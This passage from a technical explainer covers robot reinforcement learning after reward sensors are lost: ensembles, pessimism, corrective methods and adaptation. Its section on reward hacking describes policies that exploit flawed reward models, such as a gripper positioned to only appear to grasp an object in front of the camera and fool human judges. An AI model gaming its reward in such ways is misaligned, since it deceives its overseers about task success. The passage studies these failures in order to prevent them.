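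The problem is still unsolvable by the formal definition. The robot's data would be the same if watering on the right were harmful, so no amount of training could have revealed the harm. The robot succeeded because the model treated plants on the right like plants on the left, which was correct in the world the researchers had built. The input probably helped, because the network received a map centred on the robot, where a plant two cells away looked much the same in either half. A network that received absolute positions might have learned that watering is rewarded only at the positions in its log.

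The journal version adds a measure of how well a reward model carries over to places without monitoring:

$$G = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{r} - r)^2 \mid \text{reward missing}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{r} - r)^2 \mid \text{reward observed}\big]}$$

G is the model's average squared error where the robot can't observe the reward, divided by its average squared error where it can. In the half-room test, G was 1.004, so the model was about equally accurate in both halves. A value far above 1 indicates what Mohammedalamen and Bowling call overgeneralisation, in which the model applies what it has learned to cases where it doesn't hold.

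G has to be read together with the errors themselves, because a model that is equally bad everywhere also gets a value near 1. An engineer can't calculate G after the sensor is lost, since the numerator requires the missing rewards. The closest substitute is to simulate the loss while the sensor still works, for example by leaving one room's rewards out of training and then comparing the model's predictions for that room with the measurements. This only tests the kinds of difference that exist between the rooms in the log.

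### Watering the cacti

The third experiment added four cacti, all in the unmonitored right half. Each half also held four plants. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, which the robot never observed.

The robot could tell cacti from plants because three numbers in its input encoded each object's type, with 1, 1, 0 for a plant and 0, 1, 1 for a cactus. It still watered the cacti about as often as the plants.

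The log is consistent with this mistake. To predict rewards in the left half, the model had to distinguish plants from bare floor. It could use either the first number or the second, because both were 1 for every plant and 0 for bare floor. The two rules fit every measured reward equally well, but a rule based on the first number would have spared the cacti, while a rule based on the second treats a cactus as a plant. The third number was always 0 in the left half, so the model had no data on what it meant.

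The value of G in this experiment was more than two billion, mostly because the error in the left half was tiny. All rewards for watering lie between −1 and 1. If the predictions stay in that range too, the squared error can't exceed 4, so the average squared error on observed rewards must have been below about two billionths. An engineer who tested the model on held-out episodes from the left half would have found it almost perfect, with no sign that it was wrong about cacti.

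The missing information was the reward for watering a cactus. Even a few measurements of it would have ruled out the rule that the robot followed. More data from the left half wouldn't help, and neither would a better camera, since the input already separated cacti from plants.

### Training a policy on the most pessimistic models

If many reward models fit the logged data, a designer can train several and look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this that needs no list of dangerous situations or safe actions.

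The first step is to train an ensemble, a set of networks that learn from the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on the examples in a different order. Their predictions end up similar for familiar cases but may differ for new ones.

The second step is called k-of-N optimisation. In each round, a program draws N reward models from the ensemble and calculates the return that the current policy would get under each. It keeps the k models with the lowest returns and adjusts the policy to do better on average under those. The next round draws new models. Over many rounds, the policy approaches the one that maximises

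$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V\big(\pi;\, \hat{r}_{(j)}\big)\right]$$

where V(π; r̂) is the return of policy π if the reward model r̂ were correct, and r̂₍₁₎ to r̂₍N₎ are the drawn models in order from the lowest return to the highest. If k equals N, the policy simply maximises its average return over the models. With k = 1 and a large N, it prepares for nearly the worst case.

Suppose a robot has to decide whether to water an unfamiliar plant, and doing nothing is worth 0. Eight out of ten models predict a reward of 0.8 for watering, and two predict −1. The average of all ten is 0.44, so a 10-of-10 policy waters the plant. The five lowest predictions average 0.08, so a 5-of-10 policy also waters it. A 1-of-10 policy uses only the lowest prediction, −1, and leaves the plant alone. If all ten models predict close to 1 for a familiar plant, all three policies water it.

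Mohammedalamen and Bowling applied the method to a simulated botanical garden. This time the monitored half contained four plants and four cacti, so the log included the penalty for watering a cactus. The unmonitored half contained four plants, four cacti and four plants of new types, whose combinations of the three numbers did not appear in the log. They trained 500 reward models and compared the cautious policies with one trained on a single model. The table shows how many times per episode each policy watered each type of plant, averaged over 30 runs.

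| Type of plant | Single model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New, code 1, 0, 0 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New, code 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The single-model policy watered one new type about four times per episode, as often as it watered ordinary plants in that half. Its code (1, 0, 0) is the exact opposite of the code for a cactus, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling think this made it look like a "super-plant". The 1-of-10 policy watered it about a fifth as often. No policy watered the other three new types more than about once in a hundred episodes.

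Most of this reduction came without caution, from the 10-of-10 policy, which weights all the models equally and already lowered the figure from 4.01 to 1.23. Averaging the predictions probably accounts for much of that drop. The different training method may also have contributed, since the 10-of-10 policy watered ordinary plants more often than the single-model policy did. Caution itself accounts for the difference between 10-of-10 and 1-of-10, a 39% drop for the new plant.

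The figure of a fifth is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the single-model policy ran from 0.81 to 8.02 waterings, so its results must have varied greatly between training runs. That variation suggests that the models disagreed about this plant, which they must do for the method to work.

### The price of caution

Training the ensemble took about 83 hours of GPU time, or about ten minutes for each of the 500 models. Optimising the policy afterwards took less than 15 seconds. These were small networks for a grid world, and few laboratories have the computing resources to train 500 versions of a video model with billions of parameters. Mohammedalamen and Bowling list ways to estimate uncertainty with less computation as future work.

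Caution also makes the robot do less of its ordinary work. In both halves of the garden, the 1-of-10 policy watered ordinary plants about 12% less often than the 10-of-10 policy. Watering a new plant less often isn't necessarily better either, because the cautious robot would let the plant with the code 1, 0, 0 dry out if it needed water.

More seriously, the method can't correct an error that all the models share. If every model predicts a reward of 1 for watering a cactus, the most pessimistic one does too, and the robot waters it. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested the cautious policies in the botanical garden, where the log included cacti, so the results don't show whether caution would have prevented the earlier mistake. It might not have, because in the cactus experiment robots from ten separate training runs watered cacti about as often, on average, as plants, so most of their reward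 models had probably made the same error.

The 2021 study shows the same weakness with images. Its networks learned from pictures of handwritten digits. Choosing the right digit earned a reward of 1, and a wrong one earned 0. An eleventh action, described as asking for help, always earned 0.25. The researchers then tested the policies on pictures of clothing and letters, where no digit is correct. A policy based on a single network asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing pictures.

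When the researchers optimised a 1-of-20 policy separately for each picture, it asked for help on 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters, but rarely on real digits. The letters on which it didn't ask for help were ones that resemble digits, such as o, s and z. The networks presumably all treated an "o" as a zero. A robot with this weakness would be careful around objects unlike any in its log, and least careful around those that look familiar but have a different reward.

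The results also depended on what counted as the worst case. When the researchers optimised one policy for all the clothing pictures together, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on only 29% of them. The worst case in that version is the model with the lowest average return over all the pictures, and this model may still give a confident prediction for a particular picture.

A cautious policy also needs a safe action to choose. In the digit task, the help action always had the same reward, so the networks learned to predict 0.25 for it whatever the picture showed. For a physical robot, the equivalent might be stopping or calling a person. Engineers could include that action in the log in many different situations, so that the models' predictions of its reward would also agree in new situations. If the log has few examples of stopping, the predictions may differ as much for stopping as for carrying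 on, leaving the policy with no clearly safe choice.

Engineers can also use disagreement between models as an alarm while a robot is working, as the section "How can a failing reward model be detected and contained after deployment?" explains.

### Assuming the worst about rewards that nobody can observe

Kazemipour and colleagues' method assigns the lowest possible reward to every combination of state and action whose reward the robot has never observed, and it doesn't depend on disagreement between models. A policy is worst-case optimal if it is the best one under these assigned rewards. In the treasure example, going left counts as −10, so the robot goes up and takes the gold. It does so even if the treasure is on the left, because it has no way to find out.

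This rule suits only rewards that can't be observed. If the robot applied it from the start, it would avoid every untried action and never discover which were good. Many learning algorithms therefore assume that untried actions are highly rewarding until experience shows otherwise.

Optimism fails in a different way when rewards are hidden. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a robot in a corridor that can collect a small coin nearby or a large one at the far end. The robot observes a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic robot assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one. Because it doesn't observe the reward, it never corrects its estimate and makes the same choice every time. To learn the large coin's value, it would have to press the button,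 which seems wasteful under any optimistic estimate.

Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, the robot ignores the task and tries to observe rewards it hasn't observed before. In the rest, it follows the best policy it can find while assuming the worst about all rewards still unobserved. The first kind becomes rarer as training continues.

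To decide which rewards are still worth looking for, the algorithm estimates how likely the robot is to observe them. If the robot has tried an action n times in a given state and never observed the reward, an upper limit for the probability of observing it next time is

$$\mu_{\max} = 1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

where β sets how confident the robot has to be before it gives up. With β = 3, the limit is 26% after ten failed attempts and 3% after a hundred. The incentive to keep trying shrinks accordingly.

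The researchers tested this in a grid world with a treasure chest, some gold bars, a snake and several cells whose reward was always hidden. The algorithm learned to avoid the hidden cells and reach the treasure. It learned the same behavior, but much more slowly, when the monitor reported only 5% of the other rewards even while switched on. The researchers also proved a limit on the number of steps at which the policy can be noticeably worse than the worst-case optimum. This limit is inversely proportional to the lowest chance of seeing any reward that can be observed, so a drop in that chance from 100% to 5% makes the limit 20 times higher.

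An earlier algorithm started with random guesses about the hidden rewards, which nothing corrected, and it kept visiting the hidden cells. Kazemipour and colleagues note that this algorithm also eventually avoids those cells if its first guesses are pessimistic. Pessimism therefore matters most here, although their own algorithm learned faster.

The worst-case assumption was correct in this test because the hidden cells were worth −10. The test shows that the algorithm finds the worst-case optimal policy, but not that this policy is best when hidden rewards are usually harmless. In the half-room experiment, the same assumption would have stopped the robot from watering the half of the plants that were on the right.

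To apply the rule to a physical robot, a designer also has to decide what the lowest possible reward is. That is easy for a task where the reward is either 0 or 1, but harder for a walking robot whose worst outcome is an expensive fall.

The algorithm also counts how often the robot has observed the reward for each state and action, so it needs a list of separate states. With camera images, almost every state would be new and have a count of zero. The rule would then assign the lowest reward to nearly every action, including stopping, and the robot would have no reason to prefer one over another. Kazemipour and colleagues suggest replacing the counts with estimates of how often the robot has visited similar states. A designer would then need a measure of similarity that separates a cactus from a plant, with no reward in the log to show why the difference matters.

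## Why do policies exploit a reward model that is no longer corrected?

Training a policy on predicted rewards makes any behaviour with a high prediction more common, even if the prediction is too high. Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, is behaviour that raises the predicted reward without raising the true reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition, in which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. By this definition, according to the textbook, most reward functions in practical use are hackable to some degree. Once the reward sensors are gone, nobody measures the prediction errors, and the policy can keep changing in response to them.

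### From the error on the log to the error in use

Let e(s, a) be the predicted reward minus the true reward for action a in situation s, and let d_π(s, a) be the share of its steps that a policy π spends on that combination. Over an episode of T steps, without discounting, the predicted return Ĵ differs from the true return J by

$$\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi) = T\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, e(s,a)$$

The gap is therefore the model's error averaged over the situations that the new policy visits. Engineers who test the model on held-out episodes measure a different average, weighted by how often each situation occurs in the log:

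$$\varepsilon = \sum_{s,a} d_{\log}(s,a)\, |e(s,a)|$$

Multiplying and dividing by d_log connects the two:

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le T\sum_{s,a} d_{\log}(s,a)\,\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\log}(s,a)}\,|e(s,a)| \le T\,C\,\varepsilon$$

Here C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy visits a situation and how often the log contains it. If the average error is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.01 per step when C = 1 but can reach 0.5 when C = 50. If the policy visits a situation that never occurs in the log, C is infinite, and only the range of possible rewards limits the gap.

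Small changes to a policy can make C large because the probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities at each step. If a new policy is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each of 100 particular actions, it is about 130 times as likely to carry out the whole sequence (1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131).

The bound describes a worst case, in which the reward model's errors are concentrated in the situations that the new policy visits much more often. Random changes to a policy would rarely bring it close to this case. Training is more likely to, since it selects for high predictions, and a prediction can be high because the model greatly overestimates the reward.

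Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible behaviours, all with a true reward of 0, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 1,000 predictions will typically be about 0.32. A policy that picks the behaviour with the highest prediction then has a predicted reward of 0.32 but a true reward of 0, even though the model has no overall bias. It would also choose this behaviour over one with a true reward of 0.2 that the model scored correctly.

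*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, separating the question of how well a reward model fits its data from the question of what guarantees remain once a policy is optimised against it.

### One arm pose in a hundred episodes

Suppose a success classifier agrees with the reward sensor on 9,900 of 10,000 logged episodes, making it 99% accurate. In the other 100, the arm ends in the same unusual pose, which the classifier scores as a success although the sensor recorded a failure. No other episode ends in that pose.

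Now suppose training produces a policy that always ends in this pose. The pose's frequency rises from 1% to 100%, so C is 100. If each episode is treated as a single step, the bound on the gap is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The actual gap is also 1, because the predicted success rate is 100% and the true rate is 0%.

Training would favor this policy over one that really succeeds 90% of the time, because its predicted success rate is higher, at 100%. It could even favor the pose over a policy that always succeeds, if the arm can reach the pose sooner than it can finish the task. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward after 20 steps counts for 0.82 and a reward after 100 steps for 0.37.

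While the reward sensor works, each new episode in the pose gets a true label of 0, and retraining on these labels corrects the classifier. Once the sensor is gone, new episodes in the pose have only the classifier's prediction of 1. Training on them as successes would strengthen the mistake. The classifier would still be about 99% accurate on the old held-out episodes.

The example depends on the robot being able to repeat the error. If the classifier gave a false success at random in 1% of failed episodes, whatever the robot did, no policy could raise that share. Before removing a sensor, engineers can therefore check which episodes the model gets wrong as well as how many, because a hundred false successes in one pose are more dangerous than a hundred that have nothing in common.

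Engineers can also limit C by keeping the new policy close to the logged behaviour. If no outcome may become more than five times as common as in the log, the arm pose can make up at most 5% of episodes, and the predicted success rate can be at most five percentage points too high. This limit needs no new labels, so it still works after the sensors are gone. But it also restricts real improvement, because a technique that succeeded in 2% of logged episodes could account for at most 10% of new ones. Konyushkova and colleagues' learning algorithm, which copies logged actions, reduces the risk in a similar way but doesn't enforce a fixed limit.

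### Exploitation on real and simulated robots

The green-object task Singh described is a more extreme version of the example. The classifier had not been trained on failures like the odd arm movement the robot found, so checking its errors on the training data could not have revealed the problem.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested fixed classifiers as rewards on a real robot arm. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into a free slot on a shelf. After training, it failed all ten test attempts at each task. The same learning algorithm succeeded on all three tasks when the researchers kept correcting the classifier, so the fixed reward was probably the main problem.

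A policy can also fail without exploiting the reward model, because a reward that appears only at the end of a task can be too rare to learn from. In the researchers' simulated version of a door-opening task, the robot learned to open the door in only one of five training runs, even with the true success-or-failure reward. A fixed classifier may also reward the robot too rarely.

In 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues on learning rewards from human preferences, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the people judging the videos, and the reward model learned from their judgements. More labels from the same camera angle would have repeated the mistake, but a second viewpoint or a sensor in the gripper could have exposed it.

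In Verghese and Atkeson's 2026 experiment on a physical robot, VIP rewarded a gripper for reaching the right corner of an unfolded cloth. Singh and colleagues had seen much the same behaviour with a hand-written reward based on the gripper's distance from its goal position. The gripper moved straight to that position without draping the cloth properly. The robot could measure its gripper's position accurately, but that position didn't determine whether the task was done.

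*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes simulated robots with deliberately faulty reward sensors. In one test, part of the workspace acts like a button that corrupts the reward while the robot holds it. Random movements are very unlikely to produce a policy that exploits this. But when an episode's target lay inside that region, the robot went there to do its task and received an inflated reward, and the learning algorithm consistently found the fault. A fault can therefore stay hidden during early trials and affect the policy after a single ordinary task leads the robot to it.

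In another test, a legged robot received a bonus when it moved fast and hit the ground hard, to imitate a sensor that malfunctions on impact. The policy trained with the bonus ended with a lower true return than one trained without it. These experiments involve faulty sensors, not learned reward models, but both give the policy an incentive to seek out errors that raise its reward.

The textbook recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. Those metrics would reveal all of these cases, provided they didn't share the reward's flaw, but they are lost when the sensors are gone. Ibarz and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit a reward model even when the model keeps learning alongside it.

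### Using the robot's own images as failures

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed VICE, a method that learns a reward from examples of the desired outcome. For a robot with a camera, a person supplies images of the completed task. The program then alternates between training the policy to raise the classifier's score and training the classifier to distinguish the person's goal images from images the robot has collected. If the robot exploits the arm pose, images of the pose enter the training data as failures, so their score falls and the policy no longer benefits from the pose.

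In the simplest form of this method, the classifier trains on equal numbers of goal images and robot images. With enough data, its output for an image o approaches

$$D(o) = \frac{p_{\text{goal}}(o)}{p_{\text{goal}}(o) + p_{\text{robot}}(o)}$$

where the two p's are how common such an image is in each set. Goal images never show the arm pose, so its score falls to 0.

But the robot's successes also enter the training data as failures. If a share m of the robot's images show successes that look just like the goal images, those successes score 1/(1 + m), which is 0.99 when m is 1%, 0.67 when it is 50%, and 0.5 when it is 100%. They still rank above failures, which score 0. VICE's original form also accounts for how likely the policy is to choose each action, which in theory corrects for this effect.

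A success that doesn't resemble any goal image has a p_goal of 0, so its score falls to 0, like that of the arm pose. Changes in the surroundings could have the same effect. If the goal images show a room in daylight and the robot now works under lamps, the classifier can tell new images from goal images by their lighting and give every new one a low score. But a failure that looks exactly like a goal image, such as the unseated peg, keeps its high score.

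VICE needs no new true labels because it labels every new robot image as a failure, so it can keep running after sensor loss if the robot still has the goal images.

### Turning a valve and sliding beads without a reward sensor

Zhu and colleagues tested VICE in their system R3L, using a three-fingered robot hand and a single colour camera. The hand had to turn a valve to a given angle, or slide four beads along a rod until two were at each end. For each task, people collected 200 goal images in less than an hour. The robot then trained unattended, with no further labels and nobody resetting the objects.

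A test of the valve task counted as a success if the valve ended within 15° of the goal. A valve stopped at a random angle would succeed about once in twelve attempts. In the bead task, every bead had to be within 2 cm of its target, a fairly loose standard given that each bead was 3.5 cm wide and the rod was 22 cm long.

The trained policies succeeded from nearly all the starting positions. Zhu and colleagues report that one task took about 5 hours of training and the other about 17, though their paper is inconsistent about which was which. They also report that after about 20 hours, the bead policy succeeded in more than 80% of test attempts, compared with 10% for a random policy.

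VICE without R3L's other parts failed from most starting positions, though exploitation may not have been the cause. In simulated tests without resets, the object spent much of its time near the goal, so the policy had few other positions to learn from. R3L therefore alternates between the task policy and a second policy that is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states. The second policy moves the object away from the goal and probably also gives the classifier more varied examples of failure.

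These results are good evidence that a robot can learn from a reward model for many hours without new true labels. But the conditions suited VICE. The robot began with almost no skill, so most of its images really were failures. The team collected the goal images on the same hardware, and the objects did not change. Because nothing measured the objects during training, the researchers saved policies at regular intervals and tested them afterwards. If the robot had started to exploit the classifier partway through, they could have found out only from those tests.

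### Asking a person about the highest-scoring images

In Singh and colleagues' human queries, the correction comes from a person instead. At fixed intervals, the program selects the image with the highest predicted success probability since the last query, and the person labels it as a success or failure. In the arm-pose example, the pose would have a predicted probability near 1, so the program would soon select it.

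It is more common to query the images the classifier is least certain about, but Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well. The aim here is to remove false successes, and the images that a policy exploits usually have confident scores. Querying an image with a probability of 0.5 might improve the classifier's overall accuracy without correcting the error that the policy exploits.

Training started with 80 goal images per task and used 25 queries for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book. These queries covered between 0.2% and 0.4% of the robot's steps. The researchers also combined the queries with VICE. In that version, a positive answer adds the image to the goal images, while a negative answer changes nothing because VICE already counts the image as a failure. The table shows the success rates over ten attempts.

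| How the classifier was corrected | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Human queries | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE and human queries | 100% | 100% | 100% |

VICE's failure on the mug task shows that automatically labelled failures and 80 goal images aren't always enough. Queries let the person add successes that the robot had achieved in its own way. Queries alone failed on the book task, perhaps because 75 answers couldn't cover all the failures the robot encountered. The combined method solved all three tasks, which neither part did alone, though smaller differences would mean little with only ten attempts per cell.

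The queries need a person to provide new true labels, so they stop working after complete sensor loss. If someone can still answer a few questions, the highest-scoring images are good ones to ask about, as long as the person can see the outcome. Asking about a photograph of the peg or the gripper in front of the object could produce another wrong label.

### Adding failures and updating the classifier

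*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that learns tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard in 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Its reward comes from a success classifier trained beforehand for each task. If the classifier reports false successes, people can add examples of those failures and retrain it. They can correct the arm pose that fools the classifier this way once somebody notices it, but each added example needs a new true label, so they can no longer make such corrections when the sensors are gone.

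HIL-SERL also lets an operator take over the robot and correct its movements. These corrections train the policy but not the classifier, so when an operator moves the arm out of a pose that misleads the classifier, the pose's predicted reward stays as high as before. The corrections and the 20 to 30 initial demonstrations are part of the training data and probably help keep the policy near familiar behaviour, but the robot may return to the pose when the operator stops intervening.

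Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, tested a fixed classifier on a small robot arm that practised pushing candy and stowing medicine boxes while the scene changed twice during each task. They compared the classifier's output with an operator's confirmations of success, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%. The fixed classifier fell to about 46% for the candy and 40% for the boxes. A classifier that they kept updating with the confirmations ended at about 96% and 91%.

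Those figures come from single training runs, and the comparison favours the updated classifier because that classifier was trained on the same kind of confirmations used to score it. A real success that the operator didn't confirm also counted as a failure. The results show that a change of scene can make a fixed classifier unreliable, but not that the robot exploited its errors. When Zhang and colleagues removed the updates from their full system and tested it under changed lighting, the success rate was 70% for the candy and 47% for the boxes, compared with 93% and 73% for the complete system.

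EvoHIL never uses the classifier's own predictions as examples of success. Only an operator's confirmation creates a positive label, and every other frame counts as a provisional failure. This prevents a false success from confirming itself in the training data. The probability that a frame o gets a positive label is

$$P(\text{confirmed} \mid o) = q(o)\, P(\text{success} \mid o)$$

where q(o) is the probability that the operator confirms a success when one occurs. If q is 0.5 everywhere, successes get half the score they should but still rank above failures. If the operator confirms successes in one room more reliably than in another, even the ranking can be wrong.

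If all the sensors are lost and there is no operator, q is 0 and every new success becomes an example of failure. EvoHIL has safeguards against bad updates, including testing each new classifier on held-out frames from both classes. But the only confirmed successes in that test would come from before the loss. A classifier could pass by recognising the old scene, while treating every success in the new scene as a failure. EvoHIL's updates therefore depend on an operator who keeps providing labels.

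Another safeguard gives a reward only if the predicted success probability exceeds 0.95 in two consecutive frames. This filters out brief errors but not a misleading pose that the robot holds. The robot runs at ten steps per second, so it would need to hold the pose for only about a fifth of a second.

### Lowering the score of unfamiliar states

In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate progress from three images showing the start of the task, the current state and the goal. The training labels come from the order of frames in expert videos. The model outputs an average progress μ and its uncertainty, and higher uncertainty lowers the reward. This uncertainty comes from a single model, whereas cautious optimisation relies on disagreement between many models.

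While the policy learns, the researchers keep training the reward model on both the expert videos and the robot's own attempts. For the robot's images, they set the target to 0.9 times the current prediction, a method they call push-back. If an arm pose with a predicted progress of 0.8 appears in no expert video, ten fully learned updates would lower its prediction to about 0.28 (0.8 × 0.9¹⁰), removing the policy's incentive to use the pose.

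For states that do appear in the expert videos, the two kinds of training pull in opposite directions. Suppose the correct progress is y and the robot's images of a state are k times as common in training as the expert's. If both losses behave like squared errors with equal weight, the prediction settles at

$$\mu = \frac{y}{1 + 0.1k}$$

The prediction is 91% of the correct value with equal numbers of expert and robot images, but half the correct value with ten times as many robot images. If no expert video shows the state, the prediction keeps falling towards 0, even if the robot has found a valid new way to do the task.

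Ayalew and colleagues tested push-back on six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. It clearly helped the robot open a door and use a hammer. When the task was to reach a position, the return fell as training continued, and it fell more with push-back than without it. The robot already had a high success rate after 10% of the training steps. The researchers suspect that push-back then penalised it too heavily, even though its behaviour closely resembled the expert's.

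The model without push-back still outperformed the earlier methods on reaching and opening a drawer, so a frozen reward model doesn't always lead to serious exploitation. On the physical robot, the researchers used a frozen model to weight stored demonstrations, half of which were failures, so those results don't show whether push-back works outside simulation.

Like VICE, push-back needs no new true labels. It can continue after sensor loss with stored expert videos and the robot's own images.

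### What the missing labels would have decided

VICE and push-back need no new labels because they assume that the robot's behaviour is worse than the examples. They might therefore keep correcting a reward model after the sensors are gone, and R3L's results support this for a robot learning a task from the beginning. But the assumption becomes less accurate as the robot improves.

Let π* be the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the one with the highest predicted return. Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least as high as Ĵ(π*), the true return lost by choosing π̂ satisfies

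$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat{J}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - J(\hat{\pi})\big]$$

The first bracket measures how much the model underestimates the best policy, and the second measures how much it overestimates the chosen one. In the arm-pose example, the first can be 0 while the second is 1. VICE and push-back reduce the second but can increase the first.

Suppose every goal image shows a book in the left slot of a shelf, and that slot is now full. Putting the book in the right slot is a true success, but VICE's classifier learns to score it as 0. If the robot learns to do something else as a result, it loses the entire reward of 1, just as it would by exploiting the arm pose. A person could prevent this by confirming one image of a book in the right slot as a success.

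Without that confirmation, the program can't tell a newly discovered success from a false one. In both cases, the robot reaches a state that the examples don't show, and the classifier gives that state a high score. VICE and push-back lower the score in both cases, while leaving the classifier fixed keeps it high.

Labelling every outcome as a failure also produces more errors when the sensor is lost later in training. Early on, the robot fails most of the time, so most of these labels are correct. If it loses its sensor after learning to succeed in 90% of its attempts, 90% of its final outcomes would be labelled wrongly. The reward model can still rank successes that look like the stored examples above failures, but other successes become harder to learn from with every update.

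Engineers can save the policy and reward model from before the reward sensor was lost, along with later versions, as Zhu and colleagues did with their policies. Someone who visits the robot occasionally could then test a few versions and restore the best one. Those tests would supply new true labels, but far fewer than the sensor provided during training.

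## Can a robot keep adapting after the reward sensor is gone?

A robot that has lost its reward sensor still logs observations and actions, so it can learn what its actions lead to. That may be enough if its body has changed but its task hasn't. A rover with a jammed wheel earns the same reward for reaching a place as before, and only has to relearn how to get there. If the task changes as well, the new data it logs contains no information about the new rewards.

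Researchers have tried several designs that adapt without new rewards. Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *NoRML*, trained a function that replaces the reward in a single policy update. Pong, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision*, proposed SMAC, in which a frozen reward model labels new practice data. The simulated space robots of Orsula and colleagues keep updating a world model without changing its reward prediction.

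| Design | Learned with true rewards | Frozen afterwards | Updated without rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoRML | A starting policy and a function that scores transitions | The scoring function | The policy, once |
| SMAC | A task encoder, a reward model and a first policy | The task encoder and the reward model | The policy and its Q estimates |
| Orsula and colleagues | A world model with a reward predictor, and a first policy | The observation encoder and the reward predictor | The world model's dynamics and the policy |

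### NoRML: a learned replacement for the advantage

The NoRML paper considers a walking robot that has lost the tracking system that measured its distance, and whose hardware then fails or whose sensors drift. Ordinary learning would need the advantage of each action. This is the discounted reward that the robot collected from that step on, minus what it would usually collect from the same situation:

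$$A(s_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{H} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'} - V(s_t)$$

where H is the last step of the attempt. If the robot usually collects 10 from a situation and collected 12 after a particular action, the action has an advantage of 2. The update changes the policy's weights θ to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

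Here α sets the size of the change. The gradient, written $g_t$ from here on, is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely. A program can't calculate A without rewards.

NoRML replaces A with a small neural network, $A_\psi$, whose inputs are a state, an action and the next state:

$$\theta' = \theta + \theta_{\text{offset}} + \alpha \sum_t g_t\, A_\psi(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The term $\theta_{\text{offset}}$ is the same for every fault. It lets the robot explore with one set of weights and start its update from another.

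The network learns before deployment, while true rewards are available. In each round, the program picks several faults. For each one, it runs the starting policy 25 times without rewards, applies the update once, and runs the new policy with rewards. Training adjusts θ, $\theta_{\text{offset}}$ and ψ together to raise the return after the update. The network therefore learns from the true rewards which policy changes help, but it doesn't learn to predict the actual advantage. Its output can be very different from the advantage, so an operator can't use it to check how well the robot is doing.

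The next state is a useful input because it can reveal the fault. If someone has swapped the wires to two motors, the same action in the same posture moves the robot differently.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole for ten seconds while its angle sensor is off by an unknown amount of up to 10° either way. NoRML and MAML both reached the maximum reward of 500, but MAML took longer to train. MAML is an earlier method with a similar training procedure, but it needs true rewards for its update. A single policy trained on all the biases, with no adaptation, couldn't do the task.

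This sensor bias would mislead a frozen reward model that used the sensor reading to score how upright the pole was. NoRML can cope because its training covered many biases and used true rewards to evaluate which updates worked.

The second test used the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In one of the problem's two versions, the researchers swapped the commands to the hip joints. They also removed the runner's position and linear velocity from its observations, so it couldn't easily compute a reward for distance. NoRML learned faster than MAML and ended with a higher return. The single policy without adaptation got a similar return but made the runner's body rock more. NoRML adapted reasonably well from one attempt, while MAML needed at least five for a similar result.

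However, the half-cheetah had only two versions, and training covered both, so it adapts just by recognising which one it has. A fault unlike any in training would be a much harder test. Training also optimised the function for only one update, so there is little reason to expect a tenth update to help.

In *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Ada and Ugur (2024) later combined NoRML's function with a dynamics model trained on stored transitions without rewards. After one real attempt with an unknown fault, the model generated 24 more, and NoRML's function scored all 25.

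Ada and Ugur tested their method on a point that has to reach a goal while an unknown rotation deflects its movements. The method's average return was −1.02, compared with −1.20 for NoRML with 25 real attempts and −11.49 for NoRML with one. A single attempt was much less useful here than in the half-cheetah test, perhaps because it lasted at most ten steps. On the cart with a biased sensor, their method got an average return of 424 with only five real transitions, compared with 145 for NoRML with the same amount of data. On a simulated walker with unknown mass and friction, the improvement was smaller than the uncertainty in the results.

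### SMAC: labelling new practice with an old reward model

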